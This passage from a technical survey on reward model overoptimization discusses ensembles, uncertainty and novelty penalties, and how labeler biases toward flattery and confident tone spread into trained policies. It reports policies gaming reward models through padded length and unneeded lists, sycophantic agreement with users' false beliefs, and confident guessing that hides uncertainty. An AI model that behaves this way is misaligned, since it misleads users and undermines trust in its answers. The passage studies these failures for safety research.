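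The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated overall. Summaries that it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore match its overall error rate without showing which of its predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to send for labeling, a technique called active learning. A 417-million-parameter ensemble that chose 4,096 comparisons this way was no more accurate than one given the same number at random. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had reported gains from a similar method in most environments. Gleave and Irving suspect the results differ mainly because the models in that work were trained from scratch. Fine-tuning works with little data because each model stays close to the pretrained one, but this also keeps the ensemble's members close to one another.

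The test is limited evidence about penalties because it used disagreement about the probability that one summary beats another, while a penalty uses disagreement about a single response's score. It also treated a reward model as the truth, which rules out label bias, so the correlation could be even lower with human judgements of quality.

### Different seeds in fine-tuning and in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used the 25 reward models to test Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while in the other, each member came from a different pretraining run. T5-XXL, a larger reward model with 11 billion parameters, served as the judge. The table shows how often the judge scored the best of 64 Reddit summaries above a summary from the starting policy.

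| Reward used for selection | 220M members | 770M members | 3B members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning seeds differ, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretraining seeds differ, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Pretraining seeds differ, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |

Changing the pretraining seed more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble at every size. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, since the two kinds of ensemble had the same number of members and trained on the same labels. The gains were smaller on the assistant task, where the win rate with the largest members rose from 77.9% for one model to 80.5% and 81.6% for the two kinds of ensemble.

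Averaging produced almost all of the benefit in these experiments, and the penalty added very little. Subtracting the standard deviation improved on the plain mean by one percentage point with the smallest ensemble members and was slightly worse with the larger ones. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, however, the conservative rules clearly outperformed the mean when labels were noisy.

The ensembles did not always prevent overoptimization during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies with different KL weights. With a single 770-million-parameter reward model, lowering the weight from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the judge's average score for Reddit summaries from 1.51 to 1.43. With an ensemble of reward models of that size from different pretraining runs, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. But with 220-million-parameter members, the same change lowered the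 score from −0.34 to −0.82 when the policy optimized the ensemble's mean, and from −0.25 to −0.96 with the standard-deviation penalty. The linear example shows how this can happen. If the members mostly agree on the direction, a standard-deviation penalty never makes the reward decrease.

The judge, T5-XXL, had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons. The ensembles again outperformed single reward models. But the PaLM 2 evaluation showed additional overoptimization in reinforcement learning that the T5-XXL evaluation had missed, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

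### Lists, length and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds and averaged their scores. They then compared the optimized policies' outputs with the training data and found several recurring patterns that the ensembles had not prevented.

On the assistant task, the share of answers in a list format rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels gave lists no overall advantage, and the advantage must have come from the reward models. They may have learned that lists suit some questions, such as requests for steps, and extended this to questions where a sentence would do. That error would come from how the networks generalize, not from a consistent preference among labelers.

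The most natural reading is that several reward models, trained on labels that did not favor lists, extrapolated in the same direction. The 8% figures do not completely rule out a preference for lists among labelers, though. If weaker answers used lists more often, labelers could have liked lists and still rejected as many answers with lists as they chose.

The ensemble members did not agree completely. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a policy against each member alone, the frequency of lists rose to about 50% for three of the five. The other two apparently rewarded lists less, so the members may have disagreed somewhat in their scores for lists, and a strong penalty might have reduced the number of lists. The ensemble in this test used the mean score, so the result shows that averaging failed but is weaker evidence about whether a penalty would fail.

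Summary length is different because labelers did slightly prefer longer summaries of Reddit posts. After training with the ensemble, summaries were twice as long as before and much longer than those labelers had preferred or rejected. Labelers also slightly preferred summaries that copied more from the post, and the longest stretch of copied text doubled after training.

The labels supported the direction of these changes but not their size, which came from extrapolation. Slightly longer summaries may have been better, or labelers may just have liked them, but either way the comparisons contained no evidence about summaries of twice the length. All the members learned a similar slope from the same data and extended it, which corresponds to a small $s$ in the linear example.

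Both habits cast some doubt on the claim that a penalty catches errors far from the training data. Longer summaries are clearly an extremal failure, and lists on the wrong kinds of question probably are too. Both persisted after averaging over the most varied ensemble in the study, and the members appear to have agreed at least about length. An ensemble can therefore miss an error even when the labels contain no bias, if its members generalize in the same way.

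The third task suggests that not every bad result comes from scoring errors. Policies trained to summarize news without factual errors wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them. A summary that makes few claims has few chances to be wrong, so the reward models may have scored its accuracy correctly. But the reward covered only accuracy, and readers also want information. Nothing about such a summary would make the members of an ensemble score it differently, and the two kinds of ensemble gave similarly small improvements on this task.

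### Why ensembles can be too sure

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the surviving habits with an earlier finding about ensembles of classifiers. Such ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two outcomes are about equally likely, but underestimate it far from the training data.

For example, two reward models with slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 disagree noticeably about how likely a response at $t = 1$ is to beat an ordinary one at $t = 0$. They put the chance at 69% and 77%. For a response at $t = 10$ against the same ordinary one, both chances exceed 99.9%. If the true relationship has reversed by that point, both models are almost certain of the wrong answer.

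This explanation only partly applies to reward scores. At $t = 10$ the two models' scores are 8 and 12, so disagreement between scores has grown tenfold even though disagreement between probabilities has nearly vanished. Developers should therefore use scores to measure uncertainty. But the spread of the scores reflects only the difference between the slopes. Both models assume a straight line, so the spread does not include the possibility that this shape is wrong.

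### Estimates that grow with distance

A developer can use a distance-aware uncertainty estimate, which rises with a response's distance from the training data, instead of relying on disagreement among ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout and some other popular alternatives to ensembles are not distance-aware, and recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data. Yang (2024) proposes a Bayesian reward model designed to assign higher uncertainty to more distant responses.

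The simplest example is the Bayesian last layer. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers $z$, called its features, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a response is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \gamma I,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights start out near zero. Each comparison adds to $H$ in the direction in which its two responses differ, and so reduces the uncertainty in that direction.

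Suppose there are two features, clarity and rhyme, and $\gamma = 1$. In each of 100 comparisons, the two responses differ by 1 unit of clarity and have the same amount of rhyme. The matrix $H$ has diagonal entries of 101 for clarity and 1 for rhyme. A response with $t$ units of clarity has an uncertainty of about $0.1t$, and one with $t$ units of rhyme has an uncertainty of $t$. Rhyme stays uncertain even if all 200 responses rhymed, because no rhyming response was compared with one that didn't rhyme.

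This estimate is reliable for new features, but for familiar ones it has the same weakness as the ensemble. With a slope of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty lets the policy increase clarity until $t = 101$, although the comparisons covered differences of only 1 unit. The formula accounts for uncertainty in the weights but assumes that the score is a weighted sum. Like Young's formula, it does not use the labels.

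The Gaussian process, one of the methods that Eisenstein and colleagues recommend, treats the shape of the reward function as uncertain. With common settings, its uncertainty rises as soon as responses leave the range of the data, even if they only have more of a familiar feature. This is closer to what the length problem requires, but it works only if the distance measure places long, padded summaries far from the data.

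### A comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate uncertainty:

- 20 small networks that read the features of one frozen language model;
- 8 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust all the layers of a shared model;
- 20 random dropout patterns in one fine-tuned model;
- the Bayesian last layer.

The study trained them on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The underlying language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the study used adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion because of the compute they required. It tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning.

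Each method gives every response an interval of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main measure rewards confident predictions that are right and penalizes confident predictions that are wrong. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the small networks beat it on one of the three datasets.

The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The small networks and the Bayesian last layer did much better when their features came from a model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Most earlier work had started from general language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it could have done better. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to their overconfidence.

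For extremal failure, the advice about starting models involves a trade-off. Features from a trained reward model help every member predict preferences, but every member also inherits that model's mistakes. RewardBench would reveal such a mistake only if its comparisons covered it.

For two representative models, errors in the upper and lower bounds on the probability of winning stayed below 0.01. But this calibration measure penalizes only bounds that exclude the observed rate, so very wide bounds would pass easily. The widths depended on a setting, which was 2 for the small networks and 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer. The study deliberately left out policy optimization to examine the estimates by themselves. Its rankings therefore apply to a fixed test set and could change once a policy is optimized for high reward.

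### Penalizing novelty directly

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar responses without an ensemble. In reinforcement learning, an idea called curiosity encourages an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it predicts badly. Their method, which they call caution, reverses this idea.

The method starts with one reward model and takes the internal features that its early layers compute for a response. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these features for ordinary responses from the policy. On responses of the same kind it predicts well, and on unusual ones it should predict badly. With $T(x,y)$ for the reward model's features and $P(x,y)$ for the prediction, the adjusted score is

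$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2.$$

Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels. Yu and colleagues tested the method on best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also applied it to MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 responses, with the best percentage at any number of responses in brackets.

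| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Novelty penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

The reward model overoptimized on all three tasks, and the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with more responses, although their averages for the combined method end 1.5 points below the peak. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model gave the best results. On BIG-Bench Hard, almost no correct answers were left among the reward model's choices, and including it at all halved accuracy at 512 responses.

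Final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the predictor had to reproduce the reward model's features, but 74.9% at the same penalty weight when it had to reproduce the outputs of a random network. The predictors that reproduced the reward model's features most closely led to somewhat lower GSM8K accuracy, and Yu and colleagues believe this is because they had also become too good at reproducing the features of unusual responses.

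Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer on a marked line. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong calculation about laundry that lacked this line first out of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer about rodents in a pet shop included the line and rose from 976th to first. Favoring the policy's most typical responses also means favoring those that follow the instructions, so the penalty might help less on tasks without a required format.

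"Typical" here means typical of what the policy writes. If a policy already flatters its users, flattering answers will look familiar to the predictor. The penalty might also have missed the assistant's increased use of lists. About 8% of the answers that labelers compared were lists. If the policy initially wrote lists at a similar rate, a single list would not have been unusual, and only the frequency of lists changed. A KL penalty does respond to frequency, but raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% can add as little as about 0.6 to the KL divergence.

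### When the new response is better

A novelty penalty lowers the reward of an unfamiliar response whether or not the response is good. A policy that finds a shorter proof or a clearer explanation than any it has written before receives the same penalty as one that finds an exploit.

Yu and colleagues' mathematical analysis makes the underlying bet explicit. They divide the features of a response into familiar ones, which the reward model scores correctly, and unfamiliar ones, on which it can be arbitrarily wrong. They then assume that true quality depends only on the familiar features. Write $\rho$ for the variance that the unfamiliar features add to the score, divided by the variance of true quality. Ordinary best-of-n sampling then achieves a fraction

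$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

of the best available quality. If the two variances are equal, this is 71%. With caution, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit however many responses there are, so the fraction approaches 100%.

In this model the unfamiliar features act like independent normal noise, so the formula is the same as for regressional failure. Ordinary best-of-n sampling falls short, but its results still improve as the number of responses grows. The theorem therefore does not explain the declines in the experiments, where the reward model's errors were evidently related to quality.

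The result also reverses if the assumption is wrong. If unfamiliar features contribute as much to true quality as familiar ones, and the reward model scores both correctly, ordinary best-of-n sampling achieves 100% of the best available quality, while a selector that ignores the unfamiliar features achieves 71%. With these numbers, ignoring correct scores for unfamiliar features loses as much quality as trusting incorrect ones.

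Yu and colleagues recognize the trade-off. They criticize an earlier method for limiting how far the selected responses can move as a group, because this also rules out slightly unusual responses that are better. Their own method penalizes each response separately for novelty. But someone has to choose the penalty's weight, and the best value depended on how reliable the reward model was. A moderate weight did best on GSM8K, while full weight did best on the harder tasks, where the reward model was least reliable.

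An ensemble is less strict, since a new response can still score well if the members agree on a high score. This helps when the members are right, but it also lets the long summaries through. Adding a novelty penalty to the ensemble catches more of these shared mistakes but loses some real improvements.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often high-scoring new responses are as good as they look. Suppose the best familiar answer has a quality of 2. A new answer scores 3, and its true quality is 3 if the score is right and −1 if the answer is an exploit. If the score is right with probability $p$, the new answer's expected quality is $4p - 1$, which exceeds 2 only when $p$ is above 75%. To estimate $p$, the developer has to judge the quality of some of the new responses, because neither disagreement nor novelty measures it.

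## How labelers' preference for confident and flattering answers enters every reward model

People who judge new answers bring their own biases to the labels, and the two best-studied are preferences for flattery and for confidence. Reward models learn these preferences from the labelers' comparisons, and optimization then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward models have learned.

### How much labelers reward flattery

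Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. They took 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted the labelers' choices with

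$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much labelers favour that feature when the others are the same.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the labelers' choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Labelers also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

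Optimization can greatly amplify a six-point preference. A response that wins 56% of comparisons scores 0.24 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such responses over the others by about 11.

The analysis is observational, so some feature outside the 23 could explain part of the effect. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested preferences directly, using 266 common misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One response agreed convincingly, another corrected the user without explanation, and a third corrected the user and explained why.

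The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it favored the agreeing response 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the preference for flattery, because the agreeing responses were also more detailed. Sharma and colleagues had picked each of them from 4,096 candidates using a similar reward model.

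Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. Their mistakes therefore show that a persuasive falsehood can fool an independent judge. This weakness is different from enjoying flattery, but both produce labels that favour agreement.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, responses became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work the user liked.

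A harder test used a policy instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the response that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Selecting with a perfect judge of truthfulness reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic response above an available truthful one.

### From biased comparisons to a gap in reward

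In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when biased labels make a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ tell a reward model how the two groups relate. If labelers choose the agreeing response with probability $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$, the score difference needed to explain their choices is the log-odds of that probability. Averaging over all such pairs gives the bias

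$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity reproduces all of these differences. It then scores agreeing responses higher than correcting ones by exactly $B$ on average.

Since $B$ does not depend on the random seed, every ensemble member that fits the comparisons well will have nearly the same gap.

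Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins. A developer therefore needs to know how often agreement wins and by how much it wins or loses to predict what a reward model will learn.

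Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average. They also prove a safeguard. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error in predicting the probability that the agreeing response wins, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The reward gap is then at least

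$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. Any bias above 0.22 is certain to produce a reward gap in favour of agreement.

### From the gap to the policy

Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false belief with probability $p$. For a KL weight of $\beta$, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. The ideal optimized policy changes the probability of agreement by

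$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The results below assume that every agreeing response scores 0.24 points above every correcting one.

| Agreement before optimization | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 83% |

A policy that never agrees with the false belief stays that way. The increase is largest when the policy starts out undecided.

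Weak optimization favors the group of responses with the higher average reward, but strong optimization can favor a group with a few very high scores. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while 10% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections average 0.3, so weak optimization with $\beta = 2$ makes agreement more common. Stronger optimization with $\beta = 1$ makes agreement less common, because the excellent corrections have more influence. Likewise, a few brilliantly written flattering answers could make flattery more common under strong optimization, even if flattering answers score lower on average. Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, but it depends on how responses rank rather than on the size of their scores.

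Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on trivia questions and common misconceptions. Some prompts added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and others challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt and scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

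They then applied best-of-n sampling with a different policy. Drawing more responses made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. This is good evidence for the second step, from reward to policy. It also helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy rise in some tests and fall in others.

The evidence that labels caused the reward gap is weaker. Shapira and colleagues produced one group of responses by asking for support and the other by asking for accuracy, so the groups probably also differed in warmth, length and confidence. They acknowledge that a preference for an encouraging style could explain part of the gap. At least one of their prompts, about the model's favourite colour, had no false belief to correct.

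All three reward models favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts, despite their different designs, but this doesn't show that they did so on the same prompts, which matters for an ensemble. If each model favoured agreement on an independent 35% of prompts, all three would do so together on only about 4%, and their scores would often differ. If the prompts were the same, all three would make the error together on 35%.

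Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops optimization from increasing agreement with a false belief. It subtracts from the reward of each agreeing response

$$\max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

which is 0.24 in the example above. The developer must be able to recognize both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the members' scores do not supply that information. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction is minimal but leave testing it to future work.

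### When the person judging is the person flattered

A labeler may choose a response that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the labeler shares the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that the second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They conjecture that training on such judgements produces more sycophantic policies than training on those of independent labelers.

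OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, fits this conjecture. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. The update's training had included a reward based on feedback from ChatGPT users. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term signals of preference.

Reward models usually train on comparisons by paid labelers, who choose between two responses to a stranger's prompt. A user who clicks thumbs-up is instead rating a single response in their own conversation, often one about their own ideas. The withdrawn update is therefore strong evidence that optimizing for approval can make a deployed model flattering, but only indirect evidence about paid labelers.

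### Confident answers look more accurate

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone affects how people judge accuracy. Crowdworkers first marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusing to answer did. Style could therefore outweigh accuracy in overall ratings.

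Hosking and colleagues then produced 1,500 responses using hidden instructions that varied the tone. One instruction was to be authoritative and persuasive, and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged each response's errors, overall quality and assertiveness. As a check, the researchers themselves carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive responses. They saw more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, but the more careful check found fewer in the cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and contained fewer claims.

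Tone therefore moved the apparent and real accuracy of responses in opposite directions, which makes the error label bias rather than label noise. The people who designed the experiment also did the careful check themselves, and they describe it as a useful estimate but not an unbiased one.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so either one accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. The correlation does not show which causes which, since people may rate a response highly because it sounds assertive, or find it assertive because it is good.

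The evidence that training on these preferences makes models more assertive is more tentative. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Command 52B received similar ratings while sounding less assertive, so high ratings do not require an assertive tone.

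### When confidence is good evidence

Labelers are sometimes right to prefer a confident answer. Hosking and colleagues asked Command 52B for a sloe gin recipe. When instructed to be cautious, the model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin, but when instructed to be assertive, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. A labeler would have had good reason to prefer the second answer.

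A labeler who cannot check the facts may also reasonably use tone as a clue to correctness. Suppose confident answers are correct 80% of the time and hesitant ones 60% of the time, and a correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one. Confident answers are then worth 0.4 points more on average, so a labeler who scores them 0.4 points higher is making the best available estimate. If the labeler scores them 1 point higher, the extra 0.6 points are bias.

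The experiment by Hosking and colleagues shows that labelers give assertive responses some undeserved credit, because errors were harder to notice in them than in cautious responses. It does not show how much of the credit is undeserved in ordinary training data, where nobody has told the model to sound confident or hesitant. A considerable part may be deserved. In the same experiment, the careful check found fewer factual errors in responses written in complex, technical language, so at least one feature of style was a real sign of accuracy.

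### More labels from the same people

Ensemble members may disagree about a biased feature when they train on few comparisons, but their estimates converge on the biased value as comparisons increase. Suppose labelers choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 56% of the time. The correct score difference is 0, but the comparisons imply a difference of 0.24. The table gives the approximate spread of the members' estimates when each trains on its own sample of comparisons.

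| Comparisons per member | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

With 100 comparisons each, about one member in ten would learn that labelers dislike flattery, so the ensemble would at least appear unsure. With 10,000 each, nearly every estimate would lie between 0.20 and 0.28. The error would be as large as before, but the variance among members, which might have revealed it, would be 100 times smaller. If the members all train on the same comparisons, they may agree from the beginning.

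Some labelers enjoy flattery and others find it irritating, but these differences don't cancel the population's average tilt towards it. Write each labeler's tilt as $b + d_i$, where $b$ is the population average and $d_i$ is the labeler's deviation from it. As with shared and member-specific error, averaging over many labelers shrinks the deviations but leaves $b$ unchanged.

A preference for flattery can enter the reward model even if some labelers don't share it. Suppose half the labelers add 1 point for flattery and the other half subtract 0.5. When the responses are otherwise equal, the first group chooses the flattering one 73% of the time and the second group 38% of the time. The pooled rate is 55%, so a reward model trained on all the labels gives flattery a bonus of about 0.22 points, although half the labelers dislike it. The preferences cancel fully only if the pooled rate is 50%.

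Having several labelers vote on each pair has a similar limit, because voting makes a mistake less common only when most labelers avoid it. If each of five independent labelers has a 45% chance of choosing the worse response, the majority chooses it 41% of the time. If the chance is 55%, as it might be for a persuasive falsehood, the majority chooses it 59% of the time.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same distinction to changes within one person. They propose that labelers working under sustained stress may come to favour different responses, such as emotionally intense reassurance. These changes act as label noise if they are independent and average to zero, but if working conditions persistently push judgements in one direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when the labelers work independently.

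If labelers share conditions on a given day, their errors are correlated, and a large dataset contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and have a plan to test it, but no results yet. Most public evidence of strain is about people who moderate harmful content, with much less about those who compare ordinary responses.

### Flattery that was there before the comparisons

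Labelers' preferences may be only a minor cause of the sycophancy in finished models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open model families. Before preference training, developers usually train a model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The table shows sycophancy scores, in per cent, after that stage and after preference training.

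| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check and did not directly use labelers' preferences.

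The preference data still favoured sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in each model that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and used it to score the training data for agreement. In all three model families, the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones. But the fine-tuning examples scored about as high as the preference data in two of the families, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

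The formula for how optimization changes a policy helps explain why a tilt in the data need not produce a large increase. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for more. Limited room can't be the whole explanation, because the model gave up correct answers less often after training, even though that rate had plenty of room to rise. Other features that the comparisons rewarded, such as accuracy, may have outweighed the tilt.

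These results have limited bearing on reward models. All three model families were trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and that those models had gone through preference training. Some of the flattery in the examples could therefore have come from earlier labelers.

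*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before fine-tuning but present in every version after it. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found this behaviour at rates of 59% to 78% even in models that had only been pretrained. Such models are hard to score because they often produce malformed conversations, and the two studies tested them differently. Both studies still found the behaviour in models that had received supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training.

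If the bias arises early in training, the problem could be worse for an ensemble. Developers build reward models from language models that have already been through some of these stages, so every member may start with a representation in which answers that agree with the user resemble good ones. Training the members on comparisons that also favour agreement would not correct this.

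## Causal failures: raising the score without raising the quality

When a labeler compares two answers, correctness and a confident tone both affect the label, but only correctness affects quality. The policy can make its tone more confident without knowing anything more, for example by writing "it is" instead of "it may be". If the reward model gives credit for tone, this raises the score while the quality stays the same.

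Once training directly sets a model's tone, that tone is no longer a sign of knowledge. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* presents a toy version of this problem, in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward.

As with length, a reward model can learn to reward a confident tone in two ways. Labelers may reward the tone itself, which *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents as a direct arrow from the irrelevant feature to the label. Or labelers may reward only correctness, and the model learns to reward tone because confident answers in its data were usually correct. To find out which happened, one could change only the tone of some answers and ask the same labelers to judge them again. Their choices will follow the reward model's scores only if they reward tone. An ensemble may detect the problem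 if labelers reward only correctness, but it is unlikely to if they reward tone.

### When labelers reward tone itself

The argument that an uncertainty penalty misses this bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All the members learn to predict the same labels.
2. Tone really does affect those labels.
3. With enough comparisons, the labels determine how much credit tone receives.
4. The members therefore give tone nearly the same credit, and the penalty on it is close to zero.

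Suppose every ensemble member gives 1.0 point for correctness and 1.5 for confidence. A confident wrong answer then scores 1.5, and a hedged correct one scores 1.0. These scores are the same across members, so neither answer is penalized and the wrong one still scores higher. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148.

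In this example, a confident correct answer scores 2.5, so the score still rewards the policy for answering correctly and confidently when it can. But when the policy has to guess, a confident guess scores 1.5 points more than the same guess with a warning that it may be wrong, so users can no longer tell from the tone which answers to trust.

The first premise holds for the usual ensemble, whose members all train on the same comparisons. It fails if the members learn from different groups of labelers, but using different groups helps only if the groups differ in how much they reward tone.

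The evidence for the second premise is good, as the previous section showed, but a bonus of 1.5 is probably too large. The largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24. With a bonus that small, the hedged correct answer would still outscore the confident wrong one, 1.0 to 0.24. But the more confident of two answers of similar quality would still score higher, and the penalty would not prevent this.

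The third premise is the weakest. Comparisons determine the credit for tone only if tone varies separately from the other features that labelers care about. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of $\rho$ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

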